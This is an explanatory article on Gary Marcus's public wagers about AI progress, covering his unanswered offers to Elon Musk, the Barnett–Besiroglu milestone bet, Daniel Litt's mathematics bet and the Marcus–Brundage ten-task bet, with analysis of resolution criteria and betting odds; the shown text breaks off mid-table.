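# Gary Marcus's public bets on AI with Elon Musk, Miles Brundage and others

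## The 2022 offer to Elon Musk and its five tests

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the methods behind current artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 he has repeatedly offered to bet against forecasts that human-level AI is close. In May 2022 he offered a $100,000 bet to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who never replied. At the end of 2024 he agreed a different bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left the AI company OpenAI. Both the offer and the later bet use lists of tasks that Marcus thinks a generally intelligent machine should be able to do.

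### The argument over scaling

The offers stem from a dispute about deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, which makes the GPT series of language models, reported that such models' error in predicting text followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size, data or computing power cut the error by roughly the same proportion. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Marcus recounted in Fortune (2025) that much of the enthusiasm for ever larger models started with these results.

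He had set out his doubts in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus. He argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so a falling prediction error does not show that a model understands more. He also regarded the scaling laws as observations that might stop holding, and pointed to models larger than GPT-3 whose gains in truthfulness and common sense had begun to falter. He preferred a hybrid of deep learning and symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as ordinary software does.

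Some of Marcus's evidence came from tests he devised with Ernest Davis, an NYU computer scientist who works on commonsense reasoning and co-wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with him. In one test, they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander complained of a cycle in which a company releases a model, somebody (usually Marcus) finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence, a bigger model of the same type passes them, and the critics find new tasks. Alexander had rerun Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. GPT-2 had added one trophy to two and got five, while the newer model got three. It passed between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed,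 depending on how strictly one marks, and Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He argued that none of the chosen failures identified what these models supposedly lack, since bigger models kept getting past them, but he did not conclude that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

Marcus granted in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that newer models handled many of the specific examples, but he denied that they had changed fundamentally. He argued that they still had no working picture of the physical and social world, and that anyone who tried could still make them fail. He also wrote that he and Davis had not changed their standards, which they had set out in *Rebooting AI* before they had heard of GPT-2. Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Because Alexander retested only the prompts that an older model had failed, he could detect improvement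 but not decline. The criticism is fair because these models answer partly at random. A model that gets each question right half the time will pass about half of its earlier failures on a second try without having improved.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, Marcus's doctoral adviser, wrote in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that GPT-3 was superb at extrapolating text, but that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions. He added that nobody was relying on GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief.

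But Marcus's reply also has a weakness. If a repaired example never counts against his claim, and the claim has no pass mark, it is hard to see what result would count against it. Criteria that he wrote down in advance and did not change later would meet Alexander's complaint. Marcus had published a set of criteria in his offer to Musk, shortly before Alexander's essay.

### What a bet has to settle

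Two people who want to test a forecast with a bet must first agree on a date, a judge and an event described clearly enough for a stranger to recognise it. They also need a threshold, because most abilities come in degrees ("can speak French" covers everything from ordering lunch to arguing a case in court). The written conditions that decide who has won are called the resolution criteria, and one ambiguous word can make them unreliable.

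Marcus notices this kind of ambiguity when other people write the terms. Alexander predicted that the first human-level AI would be a "descendant" of the deep learning behind GPT-3. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that both camps could declare victory if the system turned out to be half language model and half symbolic program.

Then come the stakes, and the ratio between them, which sets the odds. Someone who risks a stake *S* to gain *G*, and who puts the chance of winning at *p*, expects to make

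*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *S*.

This equals zero at the break-even probability, *p* = *S* / (*S* + *G*). Suppose Ann stakes $100 against Ben's $300. Her break-even probability is 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%, so if she cares only about the money, she should accept whenever she thinks her chance of winning is higher than that. Ben is risking $300 to gain $100, so he needs a chance above 75%. If both accept, an onlooker learns the minimum confidence each of them has, but not how much more confident they are.

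### The offer and the silence

Musk called 2029 a pivotal year in a Twitter exchange with Jack Dorsey, the company's co-founder, on 30 May 2022. He added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI [artificial general intelligence] by then" (The Next Web, *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022).

Marcus answered the next day with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He spent most of it arguing that seven years was probably too short. He noted that Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a year or two since 2015. He wrote that deep learning handles common situations well, since there is plenty of data for them, but handles rare ones badly. He also argued that the field had good tools for only a few of the many parts of intelligence, and that engineers had no reliable way to build or debug complex cognitive systems,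 so fixing one fault often produced another.

Marcus set out the terms at the end. Because AGI is a vague term, he defined it as intelligence that is "flexible and general" and whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed those of humans. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had helped to bring the term into use, told him he was happy with that definition. To make it practical, Marcus listed five tasks, adapted from a piece he and Davis had just written at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five in 2029, and otherwise Marcus would win. Marcus suggested a stake of $100,000 and asked Musk to get in touch to settle the ground rules.

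Marcus mentioned no odds, so the natural reading is an even-money bet, which either man would expect to profit from if he thought his chance of winning was above 50%. Those terms should have appealed to Musk. Someone who would be "surprised" not to see AGI by 2029 presumably puts the chance well above half. At 80%, Musk would expect to gain $60,000 on average, provided he also thought that AGI would pass three of Marcus's tests.

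Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and academic, matched the $100,000, others joined him, and within days the offer stood at $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) said in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that they wanted public figures who talk up AI's near-term prospects to stand by their claims. According to VentureBeat (2022), Kevin Kelly promised Marcus any help he needed to place the bet on Long Bets, a site Kelly co-founded for public wagers in which the money goes to charity. The bet would have joined an older, related one there between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

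Musk never answered, but his silence is weak evidence of what he believed about 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, and he may have ignored the offer because he had nothing to gain from a public quarrel with a critic.

Nobody accepted the offer, so it was not a bet, and neither Musk nor Marcus will owe the other anything whether or not AI can do the five tasks in 2029. Marcus blurred this later in June, when he wrote "I bet Elon Musk $100,000" and put "no reply" in brackets after it. Alexander, in *Mantic Monday* (2022), described the wager more accurately as purely hypothetical. He also reported that Matthew Barnett had put the five tasks on Metaculus, where the forecasts at the time favoured Musk's side. The tasks therefore remained in use after the offer, mostly by people who had to work out what they meant.

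### The five tasks

Marcus worded each task as something AI would not be able to do in 2029, and ranked the tasks from those most people find easy to those that take expertise.

The first test requires an AI system to watch a film and say accurately what is going on: who the characters are, what their conflicts are and what motivates them. Marcus had proposed this "comprehension challenge" in *The New Yorker* in 2014. In 2022, he wrote that machines recognised objects well enough but could not reliably interpret a scene, and that they lacked the trustworthy common sense needed to infer unstated motives. The term "accurately" is open to dispute because human viewers also miss things and misremember plots, and Marcus specified neither how many errors were allowed nor a human standard for comparison. He also did not say whether the film could be one that thousands of reviewers had already discussed.

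The novel test requires a system to answer questions about plot, character and motivation "reliably", going beyond the literal text. Marcus and Davis expected language models to struggle because they thought the models learned how people string words together without forming a model of the world those words describe. Marcus promised to make a video admitting his error if a future GPT that was merely bigger could pass this test and the film test.

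Other people have proposed sensible rules for passing the novel test, which Marcus did not write himself. Alexander assumed that the novel must be one that no human had ever discussed anywhere the model could have read. On Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade mostly with play money, the question *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* requires a book published after the model's training, with the full text supplied, and limits the test to questions and answers.

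The third task is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. It extends a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who asked whether a robot could walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. Marcus thought the task was hard because every home is different and has its own hazards, whereas carmakers can count on engineers to build roads in much the same way from town to town. He told The Next Web that a general-purpose robot would have to control its movements, understand what people want and plan how to do it safely, and that he did not expect to see one this decade.

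The words "competent" and "arbitrary" in Marcus's cooking test are open to interpretation. Metaculus replaced both with numerical criteria, which Manifold reproduces in its copy of the question, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. A robot must cook in at least three kitchens that it did not see in training and prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes, each with three or more ingredients. It may take up to a week to learn where things are. It may fail at no more than 1% of its dishes, and it must finish within 130% of a professional cook's time. The 1% limit is severe, because a single ruined dish in a trial of twenty is a 5% failure rate. Marcus's brief wording would also fit a much gentler standard.

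The fourth test requires the system to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from conversation with a non-expert user. "Gluing together code from existing libraries" does not count. Marcus gave no separate argument for this test, but it fits his general complaint that deep learning is good at rough results but not dependable. Even a system that wrote each line correctly 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, would average one bug per 10,000 lines and produce that many lines without a bug only about 37% of the time.

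Human programmers do not reach that standard either. The Manifold question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls "bug-free" silly and untestable, and instead requires that the AI's code contain no more bugs than a human's version. It also drops the ban on gluing libraries together, because what Marcus meant by it was unclear, and allows library use at the rate normal for human programmers. With these changes, the AI only has to match human programmers, which is arguably closer to Marcus's own definition of AGI.

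The final task, which Davis framed, is formalisation. An AI system has to rewrite "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature as code that a computer can check. *Automating Math*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, explains that in languages such as Lean, a program verifies that each conclusion follows from the assumptions. Published proofs are hard to formalise because mathematicians skip steps that their colleagues can fill in, rely on results from other papers, and sometimes make small errors that do not invalidate the argument. The system has to fill these gaps and correct the errors.

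Read strictly, "arbitrary" means any proof, so one failure anywhere in the literature would be enough for Marcus. The Manifold question *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* needed a pass mark, which its creator set at 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics categories of arXiv, the preprint server. When a commenter asked whether any valid proof of the theorem would do, the creator replied that the translation had to be true to the original.

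Davis later accepted a narrower test after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised objections. For the 2024 bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, specifies 20 papers, requires the AI to get all of them right, and limits how much outside mathematics the proofs may use. A program that succeeded on 75% of proofs of either kind would pass on Manifold but have only about a 0.3% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

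### Three out of five, in one system

Marcus justified the rule of three by writing that if AI managed only one or two of the tasks, nobody could say that it had the general part of AGI. The rule is looser than it looks, because four of the ten possible sets of three tasks leave out the kitchen, so Musk could have won with software that couldn't cook. The film and the novel also test much the same ability, so a system that could follow stories would pass both and need only one more task, such as the code or the proofs.

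The rule also would not settle the argument over scaling, because Marcus made his predictions about "AI", whatever its design. If a hybrid of deep learning and symbol manipulation passed three tests in 2029, he would have lost to Musk even though he was right about how to build such a system.

The date is unclear too. Each prediction begins "In 2029", which could mean the first day of that year or the last. The Manifold questions address this by setting the deadline at the end of the year, and the Metaculus question on cooking also runs to the end of 2029. Musk had said "by then", which suggests the start. AI can change a lot in a year, and with $500,000 at stake the two sides would have argued about the date.

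In June 2024 Marcus added a condition to his letter, in italics and labeled as a later clarification, that a single system must pass the three tests, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The version The Next Web printed in June 2022 has no such requirement. Marcus has a good case that he meant it all along, since he defined AGI as one flexible intelligence and linked the three-test requirement to generality. But he had also written that Musk would win if he "or anyone else" beat three of the tasks, and a reader in 2022 could reasonably have thought that different systems could pass different tests, with one company's robot working in the kitchen and another's model writing the code.

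The change disadvantaged no one, because nobody had taken the other side of the bet. If Musk had accepted in 2022, Marcus would have needed his consent to make it, and the two would also have had to agree on what counts as a single system. Under Marcus's wording, a language model that hands a proof to a specialised program and passes back the answer could count as one system or two.

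## The larger offers to Musk and other wagers of the period

Two years after Musk ignored the five tasks, Marcus offered him a much simpler bet with ten times the stake. In April 2024, in a live audio session on X (formerly Twitter), Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. He based this mostly on hardware, believing that the number of computers dedicated to AI was growing tenfold every six to nine months, in addition to software breakthroughs. Marcus offered on X to bet $1 million that he was wrong, and moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs the company ingk.com, raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus then published an open letter in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, asking Musk whether he would take the bet. He left aside Musk's forecast that "sentient compute" would exceed all humans within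 five years, because he didn't know what sentient compute was.

Musk did not reply. Marcus wrote a few days later that the Wall Street Journal had asked Musk's staff about the bet and had heard nothing either.

Because there was no bet, no judge ruled on the forecast, but at least two people have assessed it since. Jessica Taylor rated it "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of such claims, and added that jagged capabilities made it hard to evaluate. "Jagged" means that a system can beat experts at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Marcus said in September 2026 that the forecast simply didn't come true. The verdicts differ because "smarter" can mean better on the whole, which a system can partly achieve, or better at everything, which it can't partly achieve.

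In 2025, according to Taylor's collection, Musk predicted that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". On 31 August 2026, he told Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) took this to cover coding, research, writing, legal work and design.

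Marcus offered another $1 million. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published two days after Musk's post, Marcus (2026) reported that Musk had responded to neither million-dollar offer. He also complained that Musk had changed only the date, from 2025 to 2027. Marcus is right that the date moved, and Musk no longer said "for sure" about 2026. But Musk had also changed the claim by leaving out physical work, which affects how easily a sceptic could win.

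### One counterexample is enough

Marcus acknowledged that the 2024 terms were very good for him, writing, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." He took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. To win, he and Hankejh would have needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't, and Marcus thought there were hundreds, perhaps millions.

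He listed fourteen candidates. Eleven are things that ordinary people do:

- drive in an unfamiliar place, even with oddities such as hand-lettered signs
- drive off-road without maps, across streams and around fallen trees
- learn to ride a mountain bike on forest trails
- clean an unfamiliar house
- make coffee or breakfast in a random kitchen
- babysit in an unfamiliar home
- look after an elderly or infirm person
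- pick up almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- follow a new film's twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- write engaging biographies and obituaries without hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases

The other three are achievements of the most skilled people: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus conceded that AI might achieve some of the fourteen by the end of 2025, but not all.

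The first seven of the fourteen items fit the claim badly because they require a body, and riding a mountain bike is hardly intellectual work. Musk could reasonably have said that a machine can be smarter than any human and still be unable to ride a bicycle. His 2026 wording explicitly excludes those seven. The other seven remain, although someone would have to judge the literary merit of the books and screenplays.

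The sceptic would still win if AI failed at a single task. Suppose Musk's claim covers 300 separate tasks, and AI has a 99% chance of mastering each one by the deadline, independently of the rest. On average it would fail at three. The chance that it masters all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the sceptic would win about 95% of the time. Real abilities tend to improve together, which helps Musk's side, but the sceptic keeps a large advantage as long as a single failure decides the bet.

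So a win for Marcus would refute Musk's sentence but be very weak evidence about the speed of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* how a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI model Claude proved what had been the most famous open conjecture in mathematics in November 2026. If AI can do that in December 2027 but still occasionally invents a fact in an obituary, Marcus would have a good case for collecting his million.

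### What a refusal shows

The unflattering explanation for Musk's silence is that he didn't believe his own forecasts enough to bet on them. Marcus again named no odds, which suggests even money, and Musk had said "probably". If Musk meant that, and accepted Marcus's reading of the claim, he turned down a bet he expected to profit from.

But as in 2022, Musk had little reason to accept even if he was sincere. One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market in 2024 on whether Musk would take the bet, and it put the chance that he would not at 93%. If nearly everyone expects him to ignore the offer whatever he believes, his silence is only weak evidence of what he believes. For example, if a sincere Musk would ignore such an offer 90% of the time and an insincere one 99% of the time, someone who thought there was a 50% chance he was sincere should lower that only to about 48% after hearing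 nothing. These figures are made up, but the shift is small whenever both percentages are close to 100%.

Marcus could have made Musk's silence somewhat more telling by offering odds. He thought the 2024 claim "almost certain to be untrue", so he could reasonably have staked $10 million against Musk's $1 million. Musk would then have needed only about a 9% chance of winning to break even, which would have made a refusal harder to reconcile with "probably". The offer would also have committed Marcus to being more than 91% confident, compared with more than 50% for an even-money bet. The stakes still wouldn't have given someone as rich as Musk a reason to care.

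### Seven milestones, and an early surrender

Matthew Barnett, who put Marcus's five tasks on Metaculus, and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu had made their own offer in April 2022. They were responding to a post on the forum LessWrong whose author gave AI a better than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, and Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one would happen. Takers could choose even money with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

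Unlike Marcus, they could lose their bet to a system that was far from perfect. They also wrote detailed resolution criteria, which included an inflation adjustment for computing costs and a source for how long people take to unload a dishwasher. Within months, Barnett reviewed the milestones and found fault with nearly all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
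| One training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion | Computing power was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of that would lose the bet |
| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems only need numbers put into a known method |
| Above 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems, at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
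| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on what may have been an exaggerated account of the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably unloads and stacks dishes at close to human speed | Still thought he was right |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, and the technology was already quite good |

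Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. When Barnett announced this, he said he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. Taking it was consistent with that forecast because he and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500. They would break even with a 25% chance of winning, and with a 40% chance they would gain $300 on average.

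The best objection to the offer also concerned the odds. A taker needed to be more than 50% confident for 2026 or more than 75% for 2030, but the post that the offer answered had claimed only a probability above 30%, so someone could agree with the post and sensibly decline both bets. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should find them much more likely than 30%. His reply is reasonable for the mathematics problems but weaker for the dishwashing task, since several commenters could imagine dangerous software arriving before a dexterous robot.

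Barnett changed his mind after a new model did far better on MATH than he had expected. He then downloaded and read the problems for the first time, having previously relied on other people's descriptions and hand-picked examples. He also noticed that the old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, already a weak model by then, so much of the jump had been easy to achieve. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, two years before the earlier deadline. On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett attributed the loss to expecting AI to progress too slowly and not thinking carefully about the milestones.

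He did not accept that the post had therefore been right. By his account, his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The second shift still left him decades away from the view he had bet against. He still saw a wide gap between high benchmark scores and a changed economy, and none of his seven milestones measured the economy.

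Nearly everyone passed up Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, which turned out to be a winning bet, so it is hard to read much into Musk passing one up. One reader under their post was surprised that so few of the forum's many believers in short timelines had accepted such favourable terms, and wondered whether they believed what they said. Barnett thought most of them just hadn't looked closely enough to see how weak the benchmarks were. Others had pointed to the financial terms. The 2030 version tied up a stake for nearly eight years for a 33% return, which is under 4% a year, and it paid out in futures where a believer might be dead or have no use for cash. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky by paying Yudkowsky at the start. Yudkowsky must pay him back with a premium if the world still exists in 2030.

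### Litt's bet on mathematics papers

By March 2025 Besiroglu had changed sides and was betting on AI progress against Daniel Litt, the University of Toronto mathematician whose objections led Davis to narrow the proofs test. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. For Besiroglu to win, the best models must be able by March 2030 to write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025. They must do so without detailed mathematical guidance and with no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, so Litt could expect to profit only if he was more than 75% sure of winning.

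Litt judged the bet himself, which let the two men bet on something close to what they disagreed about, whereas Barnett had settled for whatever a benchmark measured. Litt said he was looking for a repeatable ability, as a stand-in for whether AI was better than top mathematicians at research. He added that a single autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should also be enough, and that in an unclear case he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win. Such an arrangement depends on trusting the judge, and it's hard to imagine Musk and Marcus agreeing to it.

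Some months into the bet, Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the hardest problems models could solve were at about the level of a school olympiad. He found the models much weaker in number theory and algebraic geometry, his own fields, and said they could do nothing that takes a human six months. But in February 2026, eleven months after making the bet, he wrote that he expected to lose it. In the statement, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he said he had misjudged even the models that already existed, "let alone near-future models". He thought the error had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious.

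He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an interview that month, he described two mistakes. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, whereas the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He had also thought the models lacked necessary abilities that would take a long time to develop. Some arrived quickly, and the models could do without others because they were so far ahead of people in other respects.

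The Riemann hypothesis was proved three months after he conceded. If the bet had still been open, Litt would have had to decide whether the proof counted as autonomous. Mowshowitz credits it to both Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and asks how much Alpöge mattered.

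## The 2024 bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus found someone willing to bet against him. Miles Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and had left that October to research AI policy independently. They signed their terms on 30 December, with Brundage giving Marcus odds of ten to one.

Brundage had set out his view days earlier, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that did unusually well at coding and mathematics. In *Time's Up for AI Policy* (2024), he wrote that AI exceeding human performance in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years". He explained that language models first learn to imitate text from the internet, picking up facts, style and some reasoning. Developers then have them attempt real tasks and adjust them according to how well they do. Brundage thought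 that with enough of this trial and error, AI could outperform people at any well-defined task. Companies were only starting to do it on a large scale, so he expected rapid progress without any new paradigm. Marcus, by contrast, thought deep learning needed to be combined with other methods. Brundage admitted that he had no airtight argument.

His reasoning is most convincing for tasks that a computer can mark. A program can check millions of attempts at a proof or a piece of code, but nobody has a comparable way to mark a novel, and some of the tasks he later bet on are matters of taste.

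"The next few years" also has no end date, so someone could agree with the whole essay and still expect the change in 2029. Brundage was more specific in a 2025 forecast that Taylor collected, predicting "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". The bet has the same deadline, but its odds require more confidence than "very roughly" suggests.

### The ten tasks

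Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage sorted the tasks by the kind of person who can do them.

| Who can do it | Task | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | 2022 and 2024 |
| Ordinary adults | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 2022 |
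| Ordinary adults | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | 2024 |
| Ordinary adults | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 |
| Experts | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description | 2022 |
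| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | 2024 |
| The most proficient humans | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 |
| The most proficient humans | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | 2024 |
| The most proficient humans | Formalise arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature | 2022 |

None of these tasks was new. Marcus and Brundage combined the five from the 2022 offer with the fourteen from April 2024, then removed every task that needs a body, because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable hardware advances and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That left ten tasks, four from 2022 and seven from 2024, with the film task on both lists. Because they reused existing tasks, neither man could pick ones that suited him, although leaving out robotics probably helped Brundage.

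They changed some of the wording. The books, screenplays and discoveries must now be produced "with little or no human involvement". They also moved legal briefs to the expert group. In April 2024, Marcus had listed these among the things ordinary people do.

A later amendment requires the biographies and obituaries to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. Judges can look up this standard, but few ordinary adults can write a New York Times obituary, so the task no longer fits its group. The ban on "obvious" hallucinations is less strict than the rule for legal briefs, which fail if they contain a single invented case. An obituary with a wrong date that only the family would notice might pass.

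### What the judges have to decide

A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. As of June 2026, the announcement named no judges, though one of the bettors, apparently Marcus, wrote in the comments that he was not one. The terms don't explain what happens if the two men can't agree on a panel. Agreement would have been easier in 2024, when neither man knew which tasks would be close calls and which judges would be likely to side with him on those tasks.

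The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible by the deadline at modest cost, which the terms put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. No company needs to have done it already. For example, if nobody has built a good obituary writer because it wouldn't make money, Brundage can still get credit for that task. This is fair to him, since he was forecasting what AI could do, not what companies would sell. But the judges may have to guess the result of a trial that nobody has run. Trials of all ten tasks at the full budget would cost $10 million in computing alone, far more than the $22,000 the two men have staked between them.

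The single-system condition is looser than the one Marcus added to his letter to Musk. "Completely separate" systems for each task would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, because a person could not write an Oscar-calibre screenplay without having seen a film either. The cost of tailoring must be reasonable, and the judges may also rule on how general the winning system or systems are. A general-purpose model with some extra training for each task would presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether two or three systems that share the work would.

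A reader of Marcus and Brundage suggested that a specialised program such as AlphaFold could manage the Nobel task, since its developers had just won a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold would fail here because it cannot do the other tasks and because it relied on a lot of human involvement, with people choosing the problem and designing the program to solve it.

Another reader complained that the bet allowed cherry-picking, because any system can produce one brief without a false citation by luck. The complaint has some merit, since only the novel and code tasks include the word "reliably". A million dollars would also pay for many AI-generated screenplays. A person who read them all and picked the best would arguably break the rule on human involvement, but a system that picked its own best draft would only be doing what human writers do. The judges could reduce the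 role of luck by asking for several briefs or screenplays, but they aren't required to.

The code task is also loosely defined. One commenter pointed out that an operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines can express much more in one programming language than in another. He had no good fix, because a more precise rule would test the ability to write one particular program instead of general programming ability.

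Marcus and Brundage rely on the judges' discretion to handle such cases, and sometimes that is plainly better than a rule. A reader described friends who had seen *The Sound of Music* several times and still disagreed about how far viewers are meant to see the Baroness as a Nazi sympathiser. Someone, apparently Marcus, replied that nobody expected machines to be magic and that he would accept "hard to say" followed by considerations on each side. Judges using a fixed answer key would have had to mark that answer wrong. But discretion also means that two reasonable panels could look at the same systems in 2028 and name different winners.

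### What the odds imply

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. That fits "almost certain", and according to the terms, the odds reflect his strong confidence.

Marcus needs a 1/11 chance of winning, or about 9%, to break even, so his acceptance shows only that he put Brundage's chance below about 91%, as almost any sceptic would. Marcus and Brundage later added a note rightly advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

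Few other people would have taken Brundage's side at those odds. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. If they were right and the bet had been for cash, Brundage would have lost about $16,300 on average.

Brundage has pledged to donate $20,000 and Marcus $2,000 no matter who wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

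Whether the odds still measure Brundage's confidence depends on what he would have done with the money otherwise. Suppose both men would have given these sums to their favourite charities anyway, and Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar given to his own. If he wins, he redirects Marcus's $2,000 and gains the equivalent of $1,000. If he loses, his own $20,000 goes to the charity he likes less, and he loses the equivalent of $10,000. He still needs a 10/11 chance of winning to break even, because halving both amounts leaves their ratio unchanged. If the two men's tastes in charity were closer, each would have less to lose, but the break-even probability would stay the same unless their tastes matched exactly and neither had anything to lose.

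But if Brundage would otherwise have kept the money, he committed to spending $20,000 when he signed, whether he wins or loses. The two men are then competing for control of the same $22,000, and the ten-to-one odds are weak evidence of how confident he was. They may show only what he was willing to pay to make a forecast that people would notice.

The pledge makes the bet a poorer measure of belief than a cash bet of the same size. But it also gives neither man much reason to fight over an ambiguous screenplay, which matters because the judges have so much to decide. Marcus and Brundage said they aimed to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money. Each mainly risks his reputation as a forecaster.

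### How likely each task has to be

A 91% chance of at least eight successes requires a lot of each task. Suppose that all ten are equally likely and independent of each other. If *p* is the chance of success at each, the chance of at least eight successes is

45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰.

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten successes. The total reaches 10/11 when *p* is about 89%. At 80% each, Brundage would average eight successes but have only a 68% chance of winning, because he would often get six or seven.

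The tasks are far from equally likely. Brundage cannot win without at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, because there are only seven others. If AI is certain to complete those seven and has an independent chance *r* of completing each prize-level task, he loses only if it fails all three. He therefore needs (1 − *r*)³ to be no more than 1/11, which means *r* must be at least about 55%. He would have to believe that Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries by AI were each more likely than not by the end of 2027.

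Even that figure overstates his chances, because it is based on the assumption that AI will certainly complete the other seven tasks. If each of them instead has a 95% chance of success, there is about a 30% chance that at least one fails, in which case he would need two or more of the prize-level tasks.

Assuming independence also makes his position look stronger than it is here. A panel that finds AI novels lifeless will probably find AI screenplays lifeless too, so the books and the screenplays are likely to succeed or fail together. Strict judges would make all three less likely.

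| Assumption about the tasks | Chance Brundage needs for each prize-level task |
|---|---|
| Other seven certain, the three independent | 55% |
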